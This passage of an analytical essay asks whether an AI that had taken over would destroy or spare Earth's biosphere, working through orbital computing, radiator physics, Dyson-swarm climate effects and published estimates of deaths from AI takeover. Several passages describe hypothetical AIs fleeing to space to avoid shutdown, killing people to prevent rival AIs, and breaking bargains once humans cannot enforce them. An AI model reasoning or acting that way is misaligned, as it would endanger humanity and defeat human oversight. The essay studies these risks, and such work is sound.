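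These estimates may be too favourable to orbit. A reader commenting on *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* at the Effective Altruism Forum objects that chips on the ground could keep earning money after five years, while chips in orbit would be lost with their satellite, and that failure rates in space could well be higher. The consultancy BCG estimates that orbital data centres currently cost 2.5 to 3 times as much as ordinary ones. It doubts that they will become competitive, although it thinks they could be technically feasible at scale in five to ten years.

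Forethought's slow scenario has about 4 GW of computing going into orbit in 2031. Its fast scenario has up to 100 GW there by the end of 2030, which looks unlikely because Starship is still at an early stage. Neither scenario includes AI capable of transforming the economy. An AI with robot-run factories could build rockets much faster than SpaceX can, so today's launch rates are weak evidence of how much it could launch, though it would still face the physical limits on cooling and launching.

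### Cooling without air

Computers are harder to cool in space than its low temperature suggests, because there is no air to carry heat away. Orbital data centres therefore need large radiators, as Axios' *How data centers in space could become a reality* (2026) explains.

The Stefan–Boltzmann law gives the size of the radiators. A flat panel that radiates from both sides sheds

P = 2eσAT⁴

where A is now the area of the panel, T is its temperature, σ is the same constant as in Earth's heat balance and e is the emissivity, which measures how well the surface radiates compared with a perfect radiator. Good white paint has an emissivity of about 0.9.

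At 330 K (57 °C), σT⁴ is 672 watts per square metre. With an emissivity of 0.9 and two radiating sides, each square metre of panel sheds about 1,210 watts, so shedding one gigawatt takes 0.83 square kilometres of panel. In low orbit, infrared light from Earth would warm the panels and increase the area needed by about a tenth.

| Panel temperature | Heat shed per square metre | Area for 1 GW |
|---|---|---|
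| 233 K (−40 °C) | 300 W | 3.3 km² |
| 300 K (27 °C) | 830 W | 1.2 km² |
| 330 K (57 °C) | 1,210 W | 0.83 km² |
| 360 K (87 °C) | 1,710 W | 0.58 km² |

The temperature in the coldest row is roughly that of the coolant leaving the radiators on the International Space Station. Computers can use much warmer radiators, and the coolant leaving NVIDIA's newest servers is already about 55 °C. The solar panels would take up more room than the radiators. Generating a gigawatt in full sunlight at 25 per cent efficiency takes about 2.9 square kilometres of panels.

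The radiators' weight is a bigger concern than their area. The space station's radiators shed about 13 watts per kilogram, so shedding one gigawatt would take 77,000 tonnes of radiators, or more than 500 Starship launches. Forethought estimates that carbon-fibre panels could shed about 175 watts per kilogram, which would cut the total to 5,700 tonnes and 38 launches. Nobody has flown such panels at anything near this scale, although NASA has tested similar materials on the ground.

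Radiators in space would be well worth building for an AI that had outgrown Earth. Radiating 3,500 TW of heat, which could warm the planet by 6 °C if released on Earth, would take about 2.9 million square kilometres of panels at 330 K, roughly the area of Argentina. In an orbit well away from Earth, those panels would barely warm the planet.

### Would Earth or space come first?

The size of the solar system gives an AI a reason to build in space eventually, but not to stop building on Earth. An AI that wanted as much computing as possible would build on another square kilometre of forest or add another satellite, depending on which took fewer resources, and it would probably keep building in both places.

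Solar power in orbit and on the ground can be compared by the energy each takes to set up. A Starship burns about 1,000 tonnes of methane per launch, which releases 5 × 10¹³ joules. Forethought's slow scenario takes about 270 launches for each gigawatt in orbit, so the satellites' panels would take around five months to generate as much energy as the rockets burned. On the ground, Binder's plastic-film system would generate the energy used to build it in ten days, while today's solar panels take about a year. Orbit could therefore compete with the panels people make now, but an AI that could mass-produce Binder's film would use much less energy by building on the ground until it ran short of land.

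A fleet of satellites also could not fuel its own expansion. The rockets leave from Earth, so the energy to launch them has to come from power plants on the ground or from beams sent down from orbit, which would heat the planet. As long as the factories stay on Earth, industry in space can grow only if industry on Earth can supply it.

To grow independently of Earth, machines would have to mine and manufacture elsewhere. Lifting a kilogram out of the Moon's gravity takes about a twentieth of the energy needed on Earth, and because the Moon has no air, an electric catapult could do it without burning fuel. Lunar soil is rich in oxygen, silicon, iron and aluminium but contains very little carbon or hydrogen. The Moon also probably lacks the rich copper deposits that hot water formed in Earth's crust. An early lunar factory would have to import many of its materials and almost all of its chips.

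Industry in space would also start very small. Suppose an AI lands 1 GW of self-reproducing factories on the Moon when Earth's economy uses 20 TW, and both then double every year. After seven and a half years, Earth's economy uses 3,500 TW, while the lunar factories have grown to about 180 GW, less than 1 per cent of what humanity uses today. To reach 3,500 TW in the same time, the lunar factories would have to double every four months. If the AI could land 100 GW of factories, doubling every six months would be enough, but landing them would take some 27,000 launches, using Forethought's figures for weight.

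An AI that was in a hurry and faced no opposition would probably fill Earth with industry before expanding into space. Earth already has the mines, ports, power lines and chip factories. Its economy would also start 20,000 times larger than the one in space, which would have to double more than 14 times to reach that starting size. Competition between AIs would make this outcome more likely.

Earth might instead become a launch base, with mines and factories on the ground and most of the computers in orbit. This would spare some land, because solar panels in orbit take up none. But panels on all the world's barren land could supply about 1,000 TW, and putting that much capacity in orbit would take 270 million launches, at 270 per gigawatt. The satellites would weigh about 40 billion tonnes, as much as roughly 20 years of the world's steel production. If the rockets burned methane from gas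 wells, they would release over 700 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, nearly 20 years of today's fossil-fuel emissions. An AI could instead make the methane from carbon dioxide in the air, but this would take more electricity.

Satellites in low orbit tend to fall back into the atmosphere and burn up. At the same weight per gigawatt, SpaceX's goal of 100 GW a year would eventually lead to about 4 million tonnes of old satellites burning up each year, if each lasts five years. That is more than 200 times the mass of natural meteors, and aluminium in the satellites would form particles that can damage the ozone layer. SpaceX has asked to leave some dead satellites in high orbits or in orbit around the Sun, but Canales reports that the FCC postponed a decision on this and declined to do an environmental review.

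An AI could leave early if it had a small set of machines able to reproduce with little help from Earth. It might want to get beyond the reach of people who could switch it off. Low orbit would not be far enough because, as Forethought points out, satellites there are hard to break into but easy to destroy. The AI might also want to claim the best sites before anyone else. Shulman calculates that an economy doubling 12 times in a year grows 4,096-fold, so whoever starts a year ahead could have robots on the Moon and all the asteroids before the others catch up.

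Patience would also make an AI more likely to leave Earth alone. An AI that started from 1 GW instead of 20 TW would need about 14 more doublings, or 14 years at one a year. That delay would be serious in a race but trivial for an AI with a very long-term goal, such as guarding a statue for a million years. But even a patient AI would stop expanding on Earth only if it had some reason to, such as the risk of a war with people. Once it had grown strong enough in space to win such a war easily, that reason would be gone, and it could come back for Earth's metals and land.

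### Is the solar system big enough for both?

Some people who want faster AI development argue that the solar system is so large that superintelligent AIs would leave Earth alone. Eliezer Yudkowsky replies in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024), where he imagines AIs building a Dyson swarm, a cloud of solar collectors that captures much or all of the Sun's light. Earth intercepts only about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of that light, so a swarm with a gap for Earth would lose very little energy. But a complete swarm would have no gap unless its builder chose to leave one. Whether an AI would give up even that much energy for something it didn't care about depends on its motives.

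Yudkowsky and Shulman use the same ratio. If Earth receives 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's light, the Sun gives off about 2.2 billion times as much as Earth receives. Shulman's figure for the room available in space therefore also shows how little a complete swarm would gain from Earth's share.

An AI could grow enormously before anyone on Earth noticed less sunlight. The Sun's output already varies by about 0.1 per cent over its 11-year cycle. A swarm of solar collectors that caught 0.1 per cent of the Sun's light would have about 20 billion times as much power as humanity uses now. But if the swarm kept doubling every year, it would enclose the Sun ten years later.

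*Eternity in Six Hours* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, describes building a swarm of solar collectors from Mercury's material in about three decades. It might take longer in practice, because collectors block some of one another's light. *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors* (2023) considers a swarm whose members avoid colliding but often shade one another. If their orbits are random and their total area equals that of a sphere around the Sun, about 37 per cent of the light passes between them. Catching 95 per cent takes three times the sphere's area.

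### Earth's temperature inside a swarm

A swarm between Earth and the Sun would not necessarily freeze the planet, because the swarm has to radiate away nearly all the energy it catches. If it radiates evenly in all directions, Earth receives nearly as much energy as before, but as infrared instead of sunlight.

The heat balance used earlier for waste heat gives a rough estimate of the result:

σT⁴ = 390v + 340h

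Here v is the sunlight that reaches Earth and h is the infrared it receives from the swarm, both as fractions of the sunlight Earth gets today. In watts per square metre, 390 is what Earth's surface now radiates at 15 °C, and 340 is the sunlight that now reaches the top of the atmosphere, averaged over the planet.

The two numbers differ for two reasons. Earth reflects 30 per cent of sunlight but hardly any infrared, so infrared heats it more effectively. But greenhouse gases let sunlight in more easily than they let infrared out, an advantage that incoming infrared doesn't have. The estimate assumes that the swarm's infrared has similar wavelengths to Earth's own and that the atmosphere doesn't otherwise change.

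| Swarm | Sunlight reaching Earth | Swarm's infrared reaching Earth | Average surface temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0 | 15 °C |
| Catches half the light, no special gap | 50% | 50% | 10 °C |
| Catches all the light, no gap | 0 | 100% | 5 °C |
| Catches half the light, gap for Earth | 100% | 50% | 42 °C |
| Catches nearly all the light, gap for Earth | 100% | nearly 100% | 64 °C |
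| Catches all the light, no gap, sends its heat elsewhere | 0 | 0 | about −238 °C |

If the swarm were complete, with no gap, Earth's average temperature would be a few degrees lower than in the last ice age, and there would be no daylight. Infrared light of this kind carries too little energy for photosynthesis, so plants and algae would die, followed by nearly everything that eats them. Some microbes that live on chemicals from rocks would survive.

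If the swarm sent its heat away from Earth, blocking even part of the sunlight would be dangerous. Using a climate model, Aiko Voigt and Jochem Marotzke found in 2010 that dimming the Sun by 6 to 9 per cent would eventually freeze the oceans to the equator. If neither sunlight nor infrared from the swarm reached Earth, only heat from the planet's interior would remain, and the air would freeze.

Even if the swarm left a gap that let full sunlight reach Earth, its heat would still make the planet uninhabitable. A nearly complete swarm would raise Earth's temperature to about 64 °C, hot enough for the planet to start losing its water to space. By the simple formula, the swarm's heat would warm Earth by 6 °C once the swarm caught about 10 per cent of the Sun's light. With the IPCC's feedback estimate, the same warming would occur at between 3 and 4 per cent. A swarm beyond Earth's orbit would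 not block the Sun, but heat from its inner side would warm the planet in the same way.

An AI could hold Earth's temperature at 15 °C by letting less sunlight through. But if a complete swarm radiated its heat evenly, Earth could receive only about an eighth of its present sunlight without getting warmer than that, which is too little for most crops and forests. To preserve both the sunlight and the temperature, the AI would have to direct the swarm's heat away from Earth. Flat radiators parallel to the plane of Earth's orbit would send most of their heat north and south of that plane, and shiny backs on the collectors would reduce the heat they emitted towards Earth.

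If the AI left a simple hole for Earth's sunlight, it would also let out more light than Yudkowsky's figure. The Sun is over 100 times as wide as Earth, so the hole would have to be much wider than Earth for people to see the whole Sun. At Mercury's distance from the Sun, it would have to be about 860,000 kilometres across. It would let out 0.0014 per cent of the Sun's light, around 30,000 times as much as Earth receives, although collectors farther out could catch most of the light that missed Earth.

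Earth moves, and collectors closer to the Sun would overtake it. They could turn edge-on as they passed between Earth and the Sun, so the AI would lose little sunlight. Leaving a permanent gap all the way round the Sun would be simpler, but the AI would give up about 0.7 per cent of the Sun's light.

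## Would an AI with no need of a biosphere still have a reason to spare it?

An AI that could surround the Sun with collectors would have long since stopped needing technicians, rivers or a cool climate. Anything still alive on Earth would have survived because the AI had some other reason to leave it alone.

Nate Soares thinks an AI that was truly indifferent to life would have no reason to spare the biosphere. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, he answers the objection that Earth is too small a prize to bother with by arguing that the AI could both mine asteroids and clear forests. It would take a forest if the forest was worth more than the effort of taking it. Even a forest it left standing would freeze if the AI took the Sun's light.

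Soares adds that people who had just built one superintelligent AI might build another, which could rival the first. He thinks the AI would find it easier to kill people than to watch them all. A commenter replies that an AI could easily run several superintelligent guards for each person, because the guards would need little power compared with a human body. Either way, the risk of a rival comes from people, so it gives the AI no reason to harm an uninhabited forest.

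Soares also compares people to horses. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915 and about 3 million by 1960, after cars and tractors took over their work. Horses that are no longer useful survive because some people enjoy having them around. An AI that felt that way about people or forests might keep some too, but Soares says nobody knows how to build such an AI.

### How much would an AI have to care?

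The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano replied to Soares in the comments. He thinks there is about a 50 per cent chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people, but he doubts that indifference would be the main cause. He estimates that killing everyone would give an AI only between a billionth and a trillionth of its eventual resources, so even a very slight wish to keep people alive could outweigh that gain.

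A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year. Christiano points out that people spend far more than this on things they care about only a little, such as respecting gods they don't believe in. People spend over $100 billion a year on conservation, about a thousandth of the world economy. They still clear forests, partly because the people who care about a forest often don't control it. An AI that controlled everything would not have that problem, but its concern for the biosphere would have to outweigh any goals that conflicted with it.

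An AI that cared slightly about the biosphere also might not give up even a small share of its resources to spare it. If it valued one more theorem above all the world's forests, however many theorems it had already proved, it would clear the forests to prove another. Christiano's argument works if the AI sets aside a small part of its resources for lesser concerns, or if each extra theorem matters less to it than the last.

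Soares thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something resembling humans, but he expects it to build an improved imitation instead of keeping the originals. Another commenter suggests that an AI trained on human culture might learn to respect the boundaries of beings that already exist. It would not want to create people or pandas, but it would leave existing ones alone. The two disagree largely about which kind of concern training would produce. An AI that cares only about how matter ends up arranged has no reason to favour creatures that already exist.

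Ryan Greenblatt estimates the likelihood of these possibilities in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, which he describes as low-effort notes on a very speculative topic. If unaligned AIs took over, he expects about half of all people would die, with a 25 per cent chance of extinction. He attributes about 15 percentage points of that 25 to industrial growth, 5 to the takeover itself, and 4 to AIs that actively want to kill or drastically alter people. In an earlier comment on Soares's essay, he put the chance of an AI killing more than 99 per cent of people at 50 per cent, which he later cut to about 20 per cent.

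His estimate for industrial growth depends mostly on his guess that there is an 85 per cent chance AIs would have at least a slight motive to keep people alive. He puts the chance that such a motive would fail to protect them at about 15 per cent. The chance that the motive exists and works is 0.85 × 0.85, or 72 per cent, which leaves a 28 per cent chance that most people die. He lowers this to 25 per cent because some AIs might not want to grow quickly. A commenter on Redwood Research's post puts the chance of even a slight motive at no more than 10 to 15 per cent. If it is 12 per cent, the same calculation gives a 90 per cent chance that most people die.

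These estimates are for people, and industrial growth is a greater danger to forests than to people. Greenblatt notes that an AI with only a very slight motive to keep people alive might do so in shelters while boiling the oceans. He thinks preserving Earth would require an AI to give up more than keeping people physically alive would, and that keeping only digital copies of their minds would require the least.

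### The cost in sunlight

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky notes that Earth receives about 4.5 parts in 10 billion of the Sun's light. The same share of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion would be about $77. Arnault could easily spare that, but he won't send it to a stranger merely because he can. Leaving a simple hole in the swarm of solar collectors so that people could see the whole Sun would mean giving up more light, about 0.0014 per cent, which is equivalent to $2.4 million of Arnault's money.

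Measured this way, even a large gap is a small loss. The same share of humanity's income as $77 is of Arnault's fortune would be about $45,000 a year, which is less than many towns spend on their parks. Yudkowsky's comparison shows that a small loss doesn't in itself give an AI a reason to spare Earth. It doesn't show that the AI would lack such a reason, and he says he is answering only people who rely on the size of the solar system.

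### The cost in time

To spare Earth, an AI would also have to stop expanding there earlier than it otherwise could, long before it had a swarm. This might delay everything it did afterwards.

Suppose a careful AI limits its industry on Earth to 300 TW, 15 times humanity's present energy use. If fusion plants supplied the power, their heat would warm the planet by about 0.5 °C. Solar panels would warm it by up to about 0.75 °C and would fit on less than a third of the world's barren land. A careless AI keeps growing until its panels cover all of Earth's land and supply 6,000 TW. The careful AI gives up that 20-fold expansion on Earth, or about 4.3 doublings.

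It could make up those doublings in space. If each AI moves the same share of its industry into space when it stops growing on Earth, the careful one leaves earlier but takes less with it. It falls behind only if industry grows more slowly in space than on Earth:

delay = (Tₛ − Tₑ) × log₂(P₂/P₁)

Here Tₛ and Tₑ are the doubling times in space and on Earth, P₁ is the careful AI's limit and P₂ is the careless one's.

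| Doubling time on Earth | Doubling time in space | Delay from sparing Earth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1 year | None |
| 1 year | 18 months | 2.2 years |
| 1 year | 2 years | 4.3 years |
| 1 month | 2 months | 4.3 months |
| 1 week | 2 weeks | 1 month |

Christiano guesses that keeping Earth livable enough for people would delay an AI by closer to a month than a year. That fits the last row of the table, and Forethought thinks physical labour could eventually double in days or weeks. With Binder's estimate of about a year per doubling, the delay could be several years. Growth would be slower in space, but how much slower is uncertain. In a talk on the plan to dismantle Mercury, Armstrong assumes that each batch of material takes five years to become working solar collectors. But he starts with only one square kilometre of collectors on Mercury, so 300 TW of industry on Earth should be more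 than enough to begin.

An AI that wanted to fill the universe would lose little by waiting even four years. The expansion of space is carrying distant galaxies out of reach. A spacecraft leaving now could eventually reach anything within about 16.5 billion light years, and that radius shrinks by about one light year a year. The reachable volume therefore falls by about 3 parts in 16.5 billion a year, close to the one part in five billion that *The precipice* (Ord, 2020) gives. A delay of 4.3 years would lose the AI a little under a billionth of everything within reach, and a delay of a month about one part in 60 billion.

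The same loss looks larger when counted in galaxies. About three become unreachable each year, so the AI would lose around 13 through the longer delay, each with perhaps 100 billion stars. An AI that judged its options by how many theorems it could prove using those stars would want a very good reason to give them up.

An impatient AI would have another reason to avoid the delay. If it valued each year's results 10 per cent less than the previous year's, a delay of 4.3 years would reduce the total value of what it hoped for by about a third. With a discount of 1 per cent a year, the reduction would be about 4 per cent. Greenblatt notes that most kinds of impatience would also make an AI more willing to accept a deal from people instead of trying to take over.

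Competition could put an AI that spares Earth at a disadvantage even if the delay were short. Suppose industry takes twice as long to double in space as on Earth, and one AI builds on Earth first while another spares it and builds in space. When the first AI has filled the land, it can move about 4.5 times as much industry into space as the second has there by then. The ratio is the same whether the doubling times are one and two years or one and two weeks, so faster growth shortens the delay without reducing the disadvantage.

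Christiano thinks conflict between powerful AIs is the most likely reason humanity would die after a takeover, because an AI that moved a few days faster than its rivals could gain a much larger share of everything. Soares expects a single AI to gain a decisive lead quickly, which would keep any conflict short. If he is right, the winner could spare Earth without falling behind a rival, but it would still need a motive to do so.

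### What could an AI keep instead?

An AI with some reason to value living things might still choose an option that uses fewer resources than keeping the whole biosphere. The table gives rough figures for how much power each option would take.

| What the AI keeps | Power required |
|---|---|
| The whole biosphere | 173,000 TW of sunlight |
| Nature reserves on 1 per cent of the land | about 300 TW of sunlight |
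| Everyone, in shelters, with crops under lamps | about 80 TW of electricity |
| Running digital copies of everyone's brain | about 0.16 TW of electricity |
| Stored genomes of every known and unknown species | Almost none |

The figure for shelters assumes that about 1 per cent of the lamps' electricity ends up as food, and the figure for digital copies assumes that computers are as efficient as brains. Reserves on 1 per cent of the land could keep about a third of land species, going by the rule that the number of species rises with the fourth root of area. The reserves would need protection from heat as well as from land clearing. The genomes would fit on about 300 large hard drives, if there are 9 million species of plants, animals, fungi and other complex organisms and each genome takes up a gigabyte.

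### A wish to preserve nature

In *Won’t AI want to keep us happy and healthy*, on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares question the hope that an AI would protect species that do nothing for it, as people sometimes do. They expect an AI to end up with strange desires that aren't recognisably human. Even a humanlike wish to preserve nature would be selective, they argue, because people campaign for pandas while less appealing species die out. Many people would gladly eliminate the mosquitoes that spread malaria, or alter parasites whose larvae eat their hosts alive. An AI might likewise keep people but remove their loneliness or music.

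This argument gives us more reason to distrust an AI with human happiness than to expect ecosystems to be lost. An AI that wanted wild tigers would have to keep deer, forests, rain and a tolerable climate, even if it valued none of these for their own sake. An AI that admired only a tiger's appearance could keep a few in an enclosure, or just film them. A wish to preserve nature could therefore protect anything from the whole biosphere to a garden. If the AI valued wild ecosystems for their own sake, it would have a lasting reason to keep them as they are.

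The gastric-brooding frog of Australia, one of the neglected species Yudkowsky and Soares mention, also shows the limits of storing tissue. The frogs swallowed their eggs and raised the young in their stomachs, and they disappeared in the 1980s. In 2013 Australian scientists announced that they had put cell nuclei from the frog's frozen tissue into another species' eggs, but the embryos lived for only a few days. A more capable AI might succeed, but if it valued living frogs, relying on frozen tissue would be a risk.

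### Living things as a source of information

An AI that didn't value living things for their own sake might still want to study them before destroying their habitats, because billions of years of evolution have produced useful designs. For example, an enzyme from a microbe in a Yellowstone hot spring made it practical to copy DNA in the laboratory. Biologists have named only about 2 million of the world's species and have read the genomes of far fewer, so an AI that cleared the land today would lose much information that nobody had recorded.

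This gives an AI a reason to wait, but only until it has learned enough. It could survey the forests, store the genomes and then build on the land. But a genome doesn't record which animals eat which, or the songs that young birds learn from older ones. An AI that wanted to observe these things, or to see what evolution did next, would need living populations. Reserves would probably be enough for most purposes, and a detailed simulation might eventually replace those too.

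Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that curiosity would save people either. In *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, they argue that an AI could learn about the world without anything like a feeling of curiosity. If it valued interesting minds, it could build more interesting ones than ours from the same matter. If it cared about history, it might store people's brains or record how their atoms were arranged. An AI could likewise record a rainforest instead of keeping it alive, although it would first have to study the forest in great detail.

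### Trade with people

People might be able to trade with an AI for their own survival, and perhaps for the biosphere's. A common objection is that humans don't trade with ants, because people can take whatever ants have. Grace (2023), in *We don't trade with ants*, thinks this explanation is broadly wrong. Ants could do useful jobs for people, such as cleaning places that are hard to reach, but nobody can explain the job to them or agree on an exchange. An AI and people could negotiate because they could talk to each other.

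Economists have long known that trade can benefit both sides even when one is better at everything. Yudkowsky gives the example of two countries that make hot dogs and buns. One makes both faster, but the two still cut their combined work from 76 hours to 70 by specialising and trading. He objects that this doesn't show whether the stronger side would gain even more by taking the weaker side's land.

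At today's average of 0.2 hectares of cropland per person, a square kilometre feeds about 500 people. The same area covered with solar panels would supply about 40 megawatts, enough to run the equivalent of 2 million human brains on computers as energy-efficient as the brain. People would be worth their land to an AI that could build such computers only if each person were about 4,000 times as useful as the computing equivalent of one brain.

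Trade would protect more if people made a bargain early, while an AI still needed their factories or risked being switched off. They could ask it to spare forests as well as people. But the AI would have to keep its promise after people had lost any means of enforcing it. Without such a bargain, trade would protect people and their crops only while those people were useful to the AI, and it would hardly protect wild species at all.

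### Aliens, simulators and other observers

An AI might spare Earth because it couldn't be sure that nobody was watching. Spacefaring aliens might refuse to deal with an AI that had wiped out the humans who made it. The AI might also be in a simulation. *Message to Any Future AI* presents its AI reader with a case that it is probably in a simulation with an unknown number of levels, whose makers are testing how it treats humans.

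Christiano describes a way to turn this possibility into a deal. A civilisation that had kept control of its own AI could simulate other AIs that wrongly believed they had taken over, and reward those that treated people kindly. An AI that really had taken over couldn't easily tell that it wasn't simulated.

The AI might then spare Earth as insurance. If sparing Earth means giving up a billionth of its resources, doing so is worthwhile when there is more than a one in a million chance that it would otherwise lose a thousandth of them. But observers might instead reward ruthlessness, or want something unrelated to Earth. The AI would have to weigh those possibilities against the expected benefit, and nobody has a reliable way to estimate how likely any of them are.

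Christiano also thinks an AI might cooperate with distant civilisations it could never meet. If they reason as it does, its own choice is evidence of what they will choose, which gives it some reason to act as it would want them to. Soares says this idea has seemed like "mumbojumbo" whenever he has looked at it closely, but he finds it plausible that an AI would store people's brain states and sell them to aliens.

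What the AI kept would depend on what it thought the observers wanted. An observer testing its kindness to humans might not notice if every beetle in the Amazon died. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine aliens buying only a copy of Earth's records and running digital humans in a kind of zoo. An observer who wanted a living planet could give the AI a reason to preserve the entire biosphere, but only if the AI expected that observer to check. An observer many light years away might find it hard to tell a living forest from a convincing fake.
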